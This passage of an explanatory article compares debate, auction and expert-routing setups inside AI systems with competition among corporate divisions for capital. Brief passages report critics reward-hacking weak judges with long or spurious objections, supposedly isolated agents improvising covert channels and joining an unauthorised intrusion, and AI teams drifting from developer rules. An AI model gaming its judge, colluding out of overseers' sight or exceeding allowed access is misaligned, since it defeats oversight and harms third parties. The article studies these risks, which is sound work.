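# Internal competition inside AI systems as a safety mechanism or a hazard

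## What does it mean to make the parts of an AI system compete?

In internal competition, parts of one AI system contend for something they cannot all have, such as the right to act, a judge's approval or limited computing power. Engineers build such contests to get better answers, and safety researchers study them as a way to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. Large companies have long run similar contests among their divisions, and economists have studied what the companies gain and lose from them.

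Suppose a company wants a program that sorts customer records by date. One language model, the proposer, writes the code. A second model, the critic, looks for faults and reports that the code fails when a record has no date. A third, the judge, reads the code and the critic's report and decides which side is right. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the company asks the judge eight times. Six votes go to the proposer and two to the critic, so the proposer scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Ordinary software called a router then divides 100 units of compute (processor time) for the next task by score, giving 75 to the proposer and 25 to the critic.

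The example is invented, but its parts are real. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge on 976 competitive-programming problems. The scoring rule comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, who used it to train a Google model on mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

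The proposer and the critic are components, meaning parts of a system that someone can choose, reward or replace separately. The company is the overseer, which sets up the contest and uses the result, although in many systems a program does this. The judge decides which component wins, and is often less capable than the competing components.

The contest is a constant-sum game, meaning that the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side gains only what the other loses. Here the scores add up to 1 and the compute to 100 whether or not the code works, even if the judge accepts a broken program.

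That leaves room for gaming, which means winning by means that do not serve the purpose of the contest. The critic might write a long, confident complaint about a fault that does not exist, and the judge might mistake its length for thoroughness. Something similar happened in early runs by Kenton and colleagues, where the critic had no word limit and its output grew until it won on almost every problem. Gaming that a model learns in training is called reward hacking. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so a judge's random errors matter little, but a model can learn to exploit a systematic error repeatedly.

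### Three families of contest

One way to make the parts of an AI system compete is to hold an auction at each step of a task. The components bid for the right to make the next move, and the highest bidder makes it. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system built from language-model agents, each with a fixed bid and a running balance of play money. The winner acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward for that step. If a planning agent wins with a bid of 3 and the agent that carries out the plan wins the next step with a bid of 5, the planner makes a profit of 2 before the task has paid any reward. A new agent replaces any agent whose balance falls below zero.

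Auction designs differ in what the winner pays and in who sets the bid. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) studies auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. In *Agora* (2026), the system computes each bid from the agent's price, its speed, and its confidence that it can do the task, with the confidence corrected for miscalibration. *MarketBench* (2026) distinguishes literal markets, in which agents themselves price their chances of success and their costs, from routing schemes that only borrow the word "auction". This distinction matters for gaming because a component can distort only the figures it supplies itself.

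In debate, models compete over what the overseer will treat as true. Two models argue opposing positions, or one proposes and the other criticises, and a judge decides which one wins. If the debate is part of training, the winner also receives a reward. The hope is that a judge who could not have found a fault alone can still check it once someone has pointed it out, such as when a critic names an input that breaks a program. Debate need not be constant-sum. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or both lose.

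Contests between experts allocate computation. In a mixture of experts, a learned gate sends each input to a few of many sub-networks inside one model, and only those sub-networks process the input and learn from it during training. Other systems choose by ranking. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system whose agents generate, criticise and revise scientific hypotheses. A tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, the measure used to rank chess players by their wins and losses, and a supervisor agent divides computing resources among the specialised agents. The agents work as a team, and only their hypotheses compete. Co-Scientist also combines two kinds of competition, since the agent that ranks the hypotheses does so more reliably when its prompt stages a debate between them.

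### The comparison with a firm

This resembles a large company, with the overseer as headquarters, the components as divisions, and compute or reward as the budget. Economists call the way headquarters allocates money among divisions an internal capital market, and the router's 75 to 25 split is a small decision of the same kind.

The resemblance is useful mainly because in both cases the decision-maker knows less than those who inform it. Headquarters usually knows less about a division's work than the division does, so it has to decide partly on information from people who gain or lose by the decision. Managers respond by putting effort into swaying headquarters, and economists call the resulting losses influence costs. A judge relying on the critic's account of the code is in much the same position.

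Firms and AI systems also share a problem with incentives, since an employer cannot write a contract that covers every situation and a designer cannot write a reward that does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, compare firms with agent systems. In a firm, management sets the goals, and incentives come from contracts, how visible a task is, and the balance of risk and reward. In an agent system, the user or provider sets the goals, and incentives come from a reward function.

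The comparison has limits, and Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, offer a formal way to think about them. Their economic model separates competence, or how good the members of an organisation are at their tasks, from coordination, or how well they work together. In its simplest version, a firm of *m* workers with competence *L* and average coordination *y* has

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^*y* ÷ (1+*m*).

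The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The term (1+*m*)^*y* is the gain from building on colleagues' work, and the final division by 1+*m* is the cost of splitting attention among more people. When *y* is below 1, but not too far below it, output per worker peaks at a size of 1.75/(1−*y*) − 1. The human specialists in the example have *y* = 0.75, so their best firm has six members. At 0.9 the best size would be between 16 and 17, and above 1 there is no best size, because each addition makes everyone more productive. More skilled workers produce more, but the best size increases only with better coordination, because competence does not appear in the formula.

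Imas and colleagues attribute the human limit to finite attention and memory, know-how that people cannot fully put into words, and private career concerns. Copies of one AI model need not share these limits. They have identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and they can pass their entire working state to one another and pursue a common objective.

Each of these differences weakens the comparison with a firm, starting with the use of copies. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer and the critic are the same model under different prompts, and all the agents of Qi and colleagues run on one frozen model. No company has divisions made up of copies of one person. A copy may make the same mistakes as the model it criticizes, a risk that Hadfield and Koh raise for copied agents in general, whereas an outside critic in a firm brings a different background.

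A component of an AI system could in principle pass on everything it has read and written, whereas a division head gives headquarters a summary and nobody can inspect the rest of what they know. When the judge of an AI contest sees less than the contestants, this is often a design choice. Kenton and colleagues, for example, let each debater reason privately and showed the judge only the final response. More disclosure would not remove the information problem, though, because a weaker judge may be unable to follow a stronger model's reasoning even when all of it is visible.

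Components also earn no wage. In an example from Imas and colleagues, a firm can run any number of AI copies at a compute cost of 1 each. A human coder, whose skill is in fixed supply, earns 1.49 when coders are the only workers in the economy and would get 0.25 by not working. A scarce manager can bargain over pay or quit, but a component in a typical system can do neither. The play money in *Economy of Minds* only determines which agents survive and multiply. The overseer therefore doesn't have to negotiate with components, but also can't use pay to influence them. Hadfield and Koh point out that payments between people support the informal agreements that firms depend on, and that AI agents at present mostly have no equivalent.

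Finally, training largely sets a component's incentives. Managers in a firm compete without being told to, because they have careers to look after. In an AI system, a designer usually has to create the rivalry through a prompt or a reward. Hadfield and Koh note that reward functions could in principle rule out shirking, which employers can only monitor and punish. The overseer of an AI system seems to have more control than a firm's headquarters over what the parts compete for, but less assurance about what training has taught them to pursue.

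The advantages in coordination are still mostly potential. Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because of conflicts between agents, context lost in handovers and broken checks. They also cite early estimates that each doubling of a team's size increases its output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. Yet in cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of software packages and improvised a message board, on which they exchanged 70,000 messages. Some 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Components that work together poorly on assigned tasks may therefore still coordinate when their overseer wants them kept apart.

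### Better performance and better oversight

People set components against each other to improve the system's output (performance) or to help whoever is in charge tell good output from bad (oversight). These two purposes are easy to confuse. Suppose two versions of the coding system each write 100 programs. In version A, 70 programs work, and the judge approves exactly those 70. In version B, 85 programs work, and the judge approves all 100. Version B performs better, but its judge is useless for oversight because the company can't use its approvals to identify the 15 broken programs.

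The word "debate" is used for methods with two different purposes. In some systems, several models discuss a question over a few rounds and then vote, to get a better answer. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge, which they use to get a more accurate verdict on an existing answer. Good results from group discussion are not evidence that a judge can catch a wrong answer.

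*Economy of Minds* reports only performance results. In the best run, a population of small agents improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51.9 per cent for a single agent free to attempt each problem from start to finish. The population's mean score was 43.9 per cent, below the single agent's. These scores measure how many problems the agents solved, not whether an overseer without an answer key could have told the right solutions from the wrong ones.

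Measuring oversight means comparing the judge's verdicts with the truth. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge is always right and about 0 when the verdicts carry no information. Performance can improve while oversight gets worse. They describe a concurrent experiment in which the proposer's accuracy rose during training while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

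A contest's own scores cannot establish how good its entries are by an outside standard. Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system spent more time computing. But the ratings come from a tournament within the system, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses beat earlier ones in it. Gottweis and colleagues got outside evidence from laboratory experiments and from blinded expert ratings on 11 problems.

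The sharpest example of the two purposes diverging comes from teams that were not competing. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. On scales from 0 to 1, consultancy teams running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals and 0.48 lower on adherence to the developer's published rules of behaviour. The software teams had reviewers, but these tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. The gap nearly closed in two of three settings with the newer Opus 4.5, and was mostly absent with OpenAI's models. Still, the result suggests that the mere presence of a reviewer should not count as oversight. Rewarding a critic for finding faults gives it an incentive that those reviewers lacked, but also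 rewards it for reporting imaginary faults whenever the judge believes them.

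## Why do firms let their divisions compete for money?

A company with several lines of business usually has more projects than it can pay for. Its divisions seldom raise outside money on their own, so they ask headquarters, which divides the available money among them. Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein (1994), in *Internal versus External Capital Markets*, cite a corporate directory that listed 31,419 business units under 3,799 parent companies. They estimate that about eight funding decisions are made inside companies for every company that raises capital outside. Many of these units could have raised outside money themselves. General Electric funded its appliance business internally, for example, while Maytag, an independent appliance maker, raised its own money.

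The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1969 that General Electric's arrangement was the better one. In a passage that Gertner and colleagues quote, he called the company's internal market for funds "fiercely competitive". He conjectured that the company grew because of this market, in which headquarters could learn about people and proposals more cheaply than outside lenders could. Oliver Williamson made a similar case in 1975. But these arguments may show only that one well-informed lender is better than many scattered ones, and a bank can be that lender.

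Gertner and colleagues answer that headquarters, unlike a bank, owns the divisions it funds. An owner who notices that a factory needs maintenance can send in workers. A bank can only suggest it, and the manager can demand a share of the benefit before agreeing. Owners therefore monitor more. If the manager's share is half, for example, a bank stops looking for improvements once another dollar of monitoring brings less than two dollars of expected benefit, while an owner continues until the benefit falls to one dollar. An owner can also combine a failing unit's assets with those of a related unit, whereas a bank could only sell them. But managers who don't control their own assets may put in less effort because they expect headquarters to take part of what they create.

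### Picking winners

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, added an argument about comparing projects. In his argument, outside investors can't fully trust the people who run the firm, so they supply less money than it could profitably use, and headquarters has to turn down some good projects.

Suppose the firm has two divisions, each of which could borrow one unit of money against its own assets if it were a separate company. Headquarters can borrow two units against the combined assets and give both to the division with the better project. Stein calls this winner-picking. A bank that lent to two separate companies could not do the same, because the company it refused would go to another bank, but headquarters can forbid a division to pledge its assets elsewhere. Winner-picking can create value even if the firm raises no more money than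 its divisions would have separately.

Chief executives may enjoy running a large company and so invest more than shareholders would like, but this need not affect how they divide a given sum between divisions. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) restates the argument that an executive who likes running a large firm should still prefer the more valuable of two firms of the same size. The argument holds if the executive's private benefits rise roughly in line with the value of the whole firm, but it fails for pet projects, or when an executive favours an industry because it needs that executive's particular skills.

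To see what picking winners involves, suppose two divisions share 100 units of money. If a division receives *I* units, the stronger one produces 4√*I* and the weaker one 2√*I*. Each further unit adds less than the one before, so headquarters should move money until the last unit adds the same amount in both divisions, rather than give everything to the stronger one. The last unit adds 2/√*I* in the stronger division and 1/√*I* in the weaker. These are equal when the stronger division has four times as much money, so the best split is 80 units for the stronger division and 20 for the weaker.

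| Stronger / weaker division | Total output |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 40.0 |
| 80 / 20 | 44.7 |
| 50 / 50 | 42.4 |
| 20 / 80 | 35.8 |

An executive whose private benefit is 1 per cent of output would get 0.447 from the 80/20 split and 0.424 from an equal one, so would choose the same split as the shareholders. But the executive might well prefer a budget of 200 to one of 100, whatever the extra money cost the shareholders.

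The example also helps explain Stein's suggestion that headquarters may choose better in a focused firm, meaning one whose businesses are related. To divide a fixed budget, headquarters only needs to know how the projects compare. If it overestimates both divisions' multipliers by half, as 6 and 3, it still splits the money 80/20. If it overestimates only the weaker division's by half, it splits the money 64/36 and output falls to 44.0. Errors are more likely to affect both divisions when their businesses are related. A firm with two steel mills that is too optimistic about the price of steel will overrate both, while a firm with one mill and one hotel chain will overrate only the mill.

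More divisions give headquarters more projects to choose from. If each project has an even chance of being good and there is money for one, the chance that at least one is good is 75 per cent with two projects and 94 per cent with four. But each extra project also leaves headquarters less attention for the others, and if headquarters can't tell good projects from bad, it will pick a good one only half the time, however many there are. Stein concludes that an internal capital market may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees only a few projects in related businesses.

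### Does the money go to the right divisions?

Even showing that headquarters moves money between divisions is hard, because two divisions that cut investment in the same year may each simply have had worse prospects. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, avoided this problem by studying the 1986 fall in oil prices, which cost oil companies cash without harming most of their other businesses, such as Mobil's Montgomery Ward department stores. Petrochemical units, which buy oil as a raw material, should even have gained. Yet the oil companies cut investment in their non-oil units relative to the median for each industry. The cuts fell mainly on units that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

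Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, disputed this reading because most of the companies were rich in cash, and few behaved as though a shortage was forcing them to cut. Another possible objection is that businesses in different industries can do well or badly together. A Texan company's restaurants and oilfields both depend on the Texan economy, so bad news about oil may be a good reason to open fewer restaurants. Lamont removed cases like this from the data by hand. Schnure's objection seems more serious, since the argument for winner-picking begins with a shortage of money.

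Shin and Stulz (1998), in *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?*, studied diversified firms more generally, using the accounts that American firms publish for each segment of their business. A segment's investment depended on the cash flow of the firm's other segments, though much less than on its own, so money did move between segments. But this dependence was no different for segments with better opportunities than the rest of the firm, which is not what one would expect if headquarters were directing money to the best opportunities.

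Unreliable data may partly explain why some studies don't find winner-picking. Maksimovic and Phillips (2006), in *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, point out that firms decide how to divide their business into segments, and that the database company Compustat then assigns each segment an industry code. They cite research in which more than 80 per cent of these codes did not match the segment's largest industry. A researcher who uses these codes to judge a segment's opportunities could therefore easily miss winner-picking that did occur.

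The best evidence that reallocation can help comes from individual plants. In *Proximity and Investment*, Giroud (2013) studied what happened when new airline routes shortened the trip between a company's headquarters and one of its plants. Easier visits let headquarters monitor and advise the plant more closely. Investment at the plant rose by 8 to 9 per cent, and its productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rose by 1.3 to 1.4 per cent.

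*Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms* (Giroud and Mueller, 2015) found that in firms short of finance, headquarters took money and workers from the company's other plants, especially those that were less productive, outside the firm's main industries or far from headquarters. Productivity across the whole firm rose. An earlier version, *Capital And Labor Reallocation Inside Firms* (2013), reports that the increase at the favoured plant matched the decrease elsewhere. Firms that were not short of finance showed no such effect.

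This is close to what Stein's argument predicts, including the part about scarcity. The evidence is also more convincing than a comparison of segments, because a new air route changes one plant's prospects and gives headquarters no obvious reason to think worse of the others. But the new route also made the plant easier for headquarters to observe, and distant plants were more likely to lose resources. The study doesn't show how well headquarters would choose among plants it can't observe well.

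An internal capital market should be most valuable when outside finance is expensive. *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation* (Matvos and Seru, 2014) models American conglomerates in which headquarters can move money without paying outside lenders, but also likes its divisions to have similar profits. The 2011 working paper of the same title estimated the model on data from 1980 to 2006 and simulated the borrowing conditions of 2007 to 2010. It measured stress by the gap between the interest rates on loans between banks and on short-term government debt. A gap of 2 percentage points raised the cost of outside finance by more than 250 per cent. In the simulation, better allocation inside conglomerates offset 16 to 30 per cent of the financial stress of the crisis, relative to firms with no internal market.

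By their estimates, headquarters treated the weaker division as if it were 12 per cent more productive than it was, and the stronger as if it were 9 per cent less productive. In the example above, mistakes of that size would change the split from 80/20 to about 73/27, yet output would fall only from 44.7 to 44.5. Small departures from the best split reduce output only slightly when returns diminish this smoothly, but they would reduce it more if a project needed a minimum sum to work at all.

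*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of chief financial officers at diversified companies in 11 Western European countries. Of the 992 companies contacted, 115 gave complete answers. Among these, 84 per cent said they at least sometimes moved money from divisions with strong cash flow to divisions with less cash but good opportunities, a practice known as winner-picking, and 52 per cent did so often or always. But 47 per cent also said they at least sometimes spread money more evenly than financial criteria would suggest. This was more common among frequent winner-pickers (52 per cent) than among the others (22 per cent). Because few companies replied and the executives were describing their own decisions, the survey is better evidence that winner-picking is common than that it works.

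Even a perfectly informed headquarters would not always back the most productive division. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) models a firm with two divisions that has to pay heavily for outside money if its cash runs out. In this model, headquarters should favour the more productive division when cash is plentiful but the less risky one when cash is short.

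### What the argument assumes

Winner-picking works only if headquarters can judge which division would make better use of more money. Similarly, a router in an AI system needs an estimate of how much another unit of compute would improve each component's work. A judge's votes do not measure this. A component that already solves every problem it is given may win all the votes and have no use for more compute, while one that loses narrowly might win with more time. Splitting compute in proportion to scores is not generally the best choice either. With exact multipliers of 4 and 2, a router that divided 100 units in that ratio would choose 67/33 and get 44.2. The loss is small here, but the rule does not account for how quickly returns diminish, and the loss could be larger for other components.

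Stein's point about focus suggests that a router should do better when its components attempt the same kind of task. Two programs written to the same specification can go through the same tests, but no common test can compare a program with a translation. An error that affects all components equally, such as a judge's general leniency, does little harm to the split between them, but a preference for long answers favours whichever component writes more.

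A correct ranking is enough to divide a fixed budget, but it does not show whether the winner is any good, and Co-Scientist's Elo ratings have the same limit. Stein's argument also relies on an executive who benefits from the firm's total output. A router trained to maximise the judge's approval has a different objective, and may send compute to whichever component the judge approves of most.

The basic argument's other assumption is that divisions can't distort what headquarters sees. It allows for mistakes by headquarters, but not for anyone trying to cause them. In practice, many of the finance chiefs surveyed by Hoang and colleagues said that division managers bias their plans and projections to attract more money. Headquarters partly protects itself by using its own information. About 83 per cent of the finance chiefs rated top management's strategic information as very or highly important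 in allocating capital, and 79 per cent said the same of assessments of the managers' abilities.

A router is vulnerable in the same way when it relies on figures supplied by the components themselves, such as the chances of success they submit in an auction. It is safer using results from tests the components have never seen, or running times it measures itself.

The example shows why a division would want to exaggerate. Suppose headquarters believes every report, and the weaker division reports a multiplier of 4 instead of 2. The two divisions now look identical and get 50 units each. The weaker division's output rises from 8.9 to 14.1, while the firm's total falls from 44.7 to 42.4. If the stronger division also doubled its figure, the split would return to 80/20, but a headquarters that saw only the reports could not tell whether both had exaggerated, or by how much.

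## How does rivalry between divisions go wrong?

When divisions compete for money, their managers have a reason to try to sway headquarters, for example by exaggerating their forecasts. Economists call this influence activity. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, distinguish three kinds of resulting losses, or influence costs. Managers spend time on influence that they could have spent on production. Headquarters makes worse decisions because the information it receives is distorted or incomplete. Headquarters also forgoes benefits when it guards against influence, for instance when it stops moving money between divisions so that managers have no reason to ask for it.

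### Why headquarters can't simply ignore lobbying

Milgrom and Roberts ask what limits the size of firms. In principle, a large firm could leave its units alone and intervene only where that would help. It would then do at least as well as the units would as separate companies, and nothing would limit its growth. Milgrom and Roberts answer that no firm can keep to such a policy: "The authority to intervene inevitably implies the authority to intervene inefficiently." A decision that is bad for the firm can be very good for one division, so someone will have reason to argue for it.

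The problem remains even when executives are honest and intelligent. Suppose a company promises to promote its most productive worker. When the job opens up, someone else may be better qualified for it, and the company will want to choose that person. Workers who foresee this will spend time polishing their credentials. Headquarters will likewise find it hard to keep a promise to ignore lobbying, because once a manager has prepared a case, it may contain information headquarters needs.

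Headquarters can sometimes allow for a manager's bias, but only if it understands the manager's motives and what the manager is likely to know. In Milgrom and Roberts's example, the US Congress knows that the military has reasons to distort its spending requests, but it can't separate career ambition and rivalry between the services from genuine concern about security.

Milgrom and Roberts also describe the conglomerate Tenneco, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses linked to production. A Tenneco executive said the company had to apply one standard of pay to everyone, and within a year Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts think Tenneco's executives probably misjudged the effect of cutting pay, and that employees elsewhere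 in the company may have wanted the same bonuses. This is their interpretation of a single case, but it illustrates how the power to intervene can do harm even when headquarters intends not to use it.

Divisions with poor prospects have the most reason to lobby headquarters, since they have jobs to protect. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992) argue in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* that the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in firms with several units. A focused firm would have lower influence costs or none, which helps explain why companies sell units that do badly. In their model, lobbying wastes managers' time but doesn't mislead headquarters, so lobbying alone doesn't misdirect investment.

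### How a weak division gets too much money

Scharfstein and Stein supply the missing step in a model with two divisions and two periods. In the first period, each manager has a fixed amount of time, *h*, to divide between productive work, *e*, and rent-seeking, *r*, which is effort to get a larger share of what exists instead of producing more:

*e* + *r* = *h*.

In the main version of the model, rent-seeking means becoming more visible to other employers, for example by accepting needless speaking engagements. It gives the manager an outside option, a job elsewhere worth *g*(*r*). Productive work raises the division's output, of which the manager enjoys a small fraction, γ, as perks or prestige.

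In the second period, the chief executive invests *I* in the division, which produces θ*k*(*I*). Here θ is the division's productivity, and *k* increases with investment but by less and less. The manager stays only if

*w* + γθ*k*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*),

where *w* is cash pay. This is the retention constraint. The model assumes that a replacement would produce so much less that the chief executive always prefers to keep the manager. She can do so with more cash or with a larger investment in the division.

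In the earlier example, two divisions share 100 units of money and produce 4√*I* and 2√*I*. If each manager gets 10 per cent of their own division's output, the best split, 80/20, gives the stronger division's manager 3.58 and the weaker division's manager 0.89.

Now suppose that either manager could spend some time polishing a résumé and obtain an outside offer worth 1.41. The stronger division's manager would gain nothing from the offer, because staying is already worth more. The weaker division's manager could use it to demand another 0.52. That manager also loses less output by spending time this way, because an hour of work in the weaker division produces half as much. If the lost output reduces that manager's first-period benefits by 0.30, the same hours would reduce the other manager's by 0.60. The weaker division's manager therefore gains a net 0.22 by rent-seeking.

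Scharfstein and Stein accept the objection that other employers may be keener to hire someone from a successful division, but reply that this effect would have to be large to reverse their result. A manager with a profitable division and a large budget has little wish to leave, however good the offers.

Investors would prefer that the chief executive pay the extra 0.52 in cash and keep the 80/20 split. But she is their agent and has interests of her own. She may be able to spend whatever is left in the operating budget on things she enjoys, such as travel. If she owns shares that she plans to sell soon, she may want to hold down wages to raise reported profits. The capital budget is different because she has to invest it somewhere in the firm, so if she moves it between divisions, she loses only her own share of the lost output.

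Suppose that the chief executive's share is also 10 per cent, and that she bears the full cost of any cash she pays out. If she raises the weaker division's budget from 20 to 50, its manager's benefit rises to 1.41 and she doesn't need to pay any cash. The firm's output falls from 44.7 to 42.4, a loss of about 5 per cent. Her share of that loss is 0.23, less than the 0.52 in cash she avoids paying. Investors lose 2.29 in output, although a cash payment of 0.52 would have kept the manager.

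The chief executive's own share of output, φ, limits how much money she will shift to the weaker division. She stops no later than the point where one more unit of money would add 1 + γ/φ times as much output in the stronger division as in the weaker. With both shares at 10 per cent, this ratio is 2, which gives exactly the 50/50 split. If she bore the whole loss of output, she would stop at about 77/23 and output would fall by only 0.03. The model therefore predicts large distortions when the chief executive has a small stake and the divisions differ greatly in strength. If both divisions are weak, both managers threaten to leave, and taking money from one to satisfy the other saves nothing, so she pays both in cash and divides the investment efficiently.

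When both divisions are moderately strong, the model has two possible outcomes. In the first, neither manager seeks rents. In the second, the managers seek rents only because each expects the other to, and both end up worse off.

The chief executive in this model chooses a 50/50 split despite knowing both multipliers exactly. Nobody deceives anyone, so better information would not prevent this split the way it would prevent one caused by an exaggerated report.

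In a variant that Scharfstein and Stein call "scorched earth", managers make themselves hard to replace. They might keep opaque accounts or hide information that a successor would need. They have no better job to go to, but output falls by *g*(*r*) if they leave, so they can bargain for part of what the firm would lose. The results are broadly similar to those of the main version.

An even split can also make sense if it gets divisions to cooperate. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, model divisions whose managers can work together or look after themselves. NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of their working paper, gives the example of Gucci handbags and Gucci perfume. Both lines benefit from the brand's reputation for quality, but either could cut quality to raise its own profits. Headquarters can't just order the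 managers to cooperate, so it moves money from the division with better opportunities to the one with worse opportunities. In the 100-unit example, an equal split would be worthwhile if the resulting cooperation added more than 2.3 to output.

In both theories, the tilt is greatest when divisions are very unequal. But only Scharfstein and Stein predict that it will be worse in firms whose top managers have weak incentives, because in the other model headquarters acts in the owners' interest.

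### Do conglomerates really invest this way?

Most tests use Tobin's Q, which compares the market value of a business with the cost of replacing its assets. A high Q suggests good investment opportunities. A division has no share price of its own, so researchers usually use the Q of independent firms in its industry instead.

*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) studied 165 firms that were conglomerates in 1979. Their divisions in high-Q manufacturing industries tended to invest less than stand-alone firms in the same industries, and their divisions in low-Q industries tended to invest more. The pattern was stronger where management owned little of the company, as the model of self-interested chief executives predicts. By 1994, only 53 of the 165 were still independent diversified conglomerates. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business,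 and their investment had become more like that of their stand-alone peers.

Ozbas and Scharfstein (2010), in *Evidence on the Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, also found that investment in conglomerates' unrelated divisions responded less to Q than investment in independent firms did, again especially where top managers had small stakes. But the difference came from divisions in high-Q industries investing too little. This is stronger evidence that conglomerates underfund their strong divisions than that they overfund their weak ones.

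These comparisons assume that a conglomerate's division has the same opportunities as an independent firm in its industry. Scharfstein and Stein report that Judith Chevalier challenged this assumption in 1999, and in reply they cite research that followed the same divisions before and after they left a conglomerate and found that investment responded much more to Q afterwards. However, *Spin-offs, divestitures, and conglomerate investment* (2006) reports no improvement in efficiency after correcting for errors in Q and for differences between firms that sell divisions and firms that don't. The segment data are also unreliable, as Maksimovic and Phillips point out, so the case for widespread misallocation is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

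The tilt that Matvos and Seru estimated would reduce output by only 0.2 in the example, so the 50/50 split is an extreme case.

A related dispute concerns the diversification discount, the amount by which a diversified firm's market value falls short of the combined value of comparable single-business firms. Rajan and colleagues put it at 9.6 per cent on average, according to NBER, with larger discounts for firms whose divisions had more varied opportunities. Villalonga (2004) quotes other researchers' estimate of about 15 per cent for 1986 to 1991, which they described as value destroyed by diversification.

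But firms choose to diversify, and those that do may already be in trouble. *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (Campa and Kedia, 2002) used three statistical methods to control for this. The discount always shrank and sometimes became a premium. Villalonga also cites research in which at least half of the discount appeared because diversifying firms bought businesses that were already trading at a discount.

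*Disappearing Discounts* (Kim, 2020) gives some reason to think that poor management still contributes to the conglomerate discount. When activist hedge funds targeted conglomerates, the discount disappeared and the companies invested more in the segments with better growth opportunities. Activists presumably choose companies they think they can improve, so this is weak evidence about the average conglomerate. The discount by itself isn't good evidence of lobbying, because too many other things can cause it.

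### Who gets the money inside a firm?

Internal company records give more direct evidence. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) examines the planned and actual budgets of 20 business units, run by 43 unit heads between 2002 and 2006, in a multinational with more than 100,000 employees. The units spent less than their approved investment budgets about 85 per cent of the time, apparently because managers had asked for more than they expected to need.

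This slack became useful when headquarters suddenly had spare cash. On eight occasions the company sold stakes in other businesses, raising on average about two and a half times its annual capital spending. Investment rose across the units, but the more powerful and better-connected managers raised theirs by about 40 per cent more than their peers did. The researchers measured power partly by a manager's career at the firm, personal contacts and similarity to the chief executive. The sales had little to do with the units' own businesses, so better opportunities are unlikely to explain the difference. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that powerful managers overinvested and that their units performed worse afterwards.

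This was one company that wasn't short of money, so we can learn little from it about how headquarters behaves when it has to turn down good projects, which is where the argument for internal capital markets is strongest. But it does suggest that lobbying can succeed even under strict procedures. Large projects needed a calculation showing that they would create value, but many could pass that test, and the board also considered vaguer matters such as strategic fit and the manager's reputation.

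*Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) studies large American companies in the S&P 500. Division managers who had social ties to the chief executive, such as a shared former employer or university, received 9.2 per cent more capital, or about $5.3 million a year. Formal influence, such as a seat on the board, had no significant effect. To separate the effect of the ties from that of the manager's and division's quality, the paper examines cases where the chief executive changed and the manager stayed. It attributes about two thirds of the extra money to decisions made after a manager was appointed, and the rest to connected managers being appointed to divisions that already received more.

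The ties weren't always harmful. In companies with weak governance, they were associated with less efficient investment and lower firm value, which suggests favouritism. But in companies that outsiders had trouble judging (measured in the 2011 working paper partly by how much analysts' forecasts disagreed), they were associated with better investment and higher value, possibly because a chief executive understands and trusts a familiar manager's information more. Ties between the division managers themselves may also help. In *Social Connections and Capital Allocation in Multidivisional Firms* (Jandik and Salikhova, 2025), divisions whose managers had more of these ties matched their investment more closely to their growth opportunities.

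In the European survey by Hoang and colleagues, finance chiefs described wasteful lobbying for capital as particularly common. But when asked why companies spread money more evenly than financial criteria suggest, they mainly cited the signal that an allocation sends to people inside and outside the firm. Employees and customers might take a cut to a division's budget as a sign that the company has lost faith in it. Companies can therefore spread money evenly without any division having lobbied successfully.

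### Sears

The American retailer Sears made rivalry between its divisions company policy. In 2008 its chairman, the hedge-fund manager Eddie Lampert, broke the company into more than 30 units, each with its own president and profit-and-loss account. The units competed for his money and attention. Mina Kimes described the results in Bloomberg Businessweek in July 2013, after interviewing more than 40 former executives.

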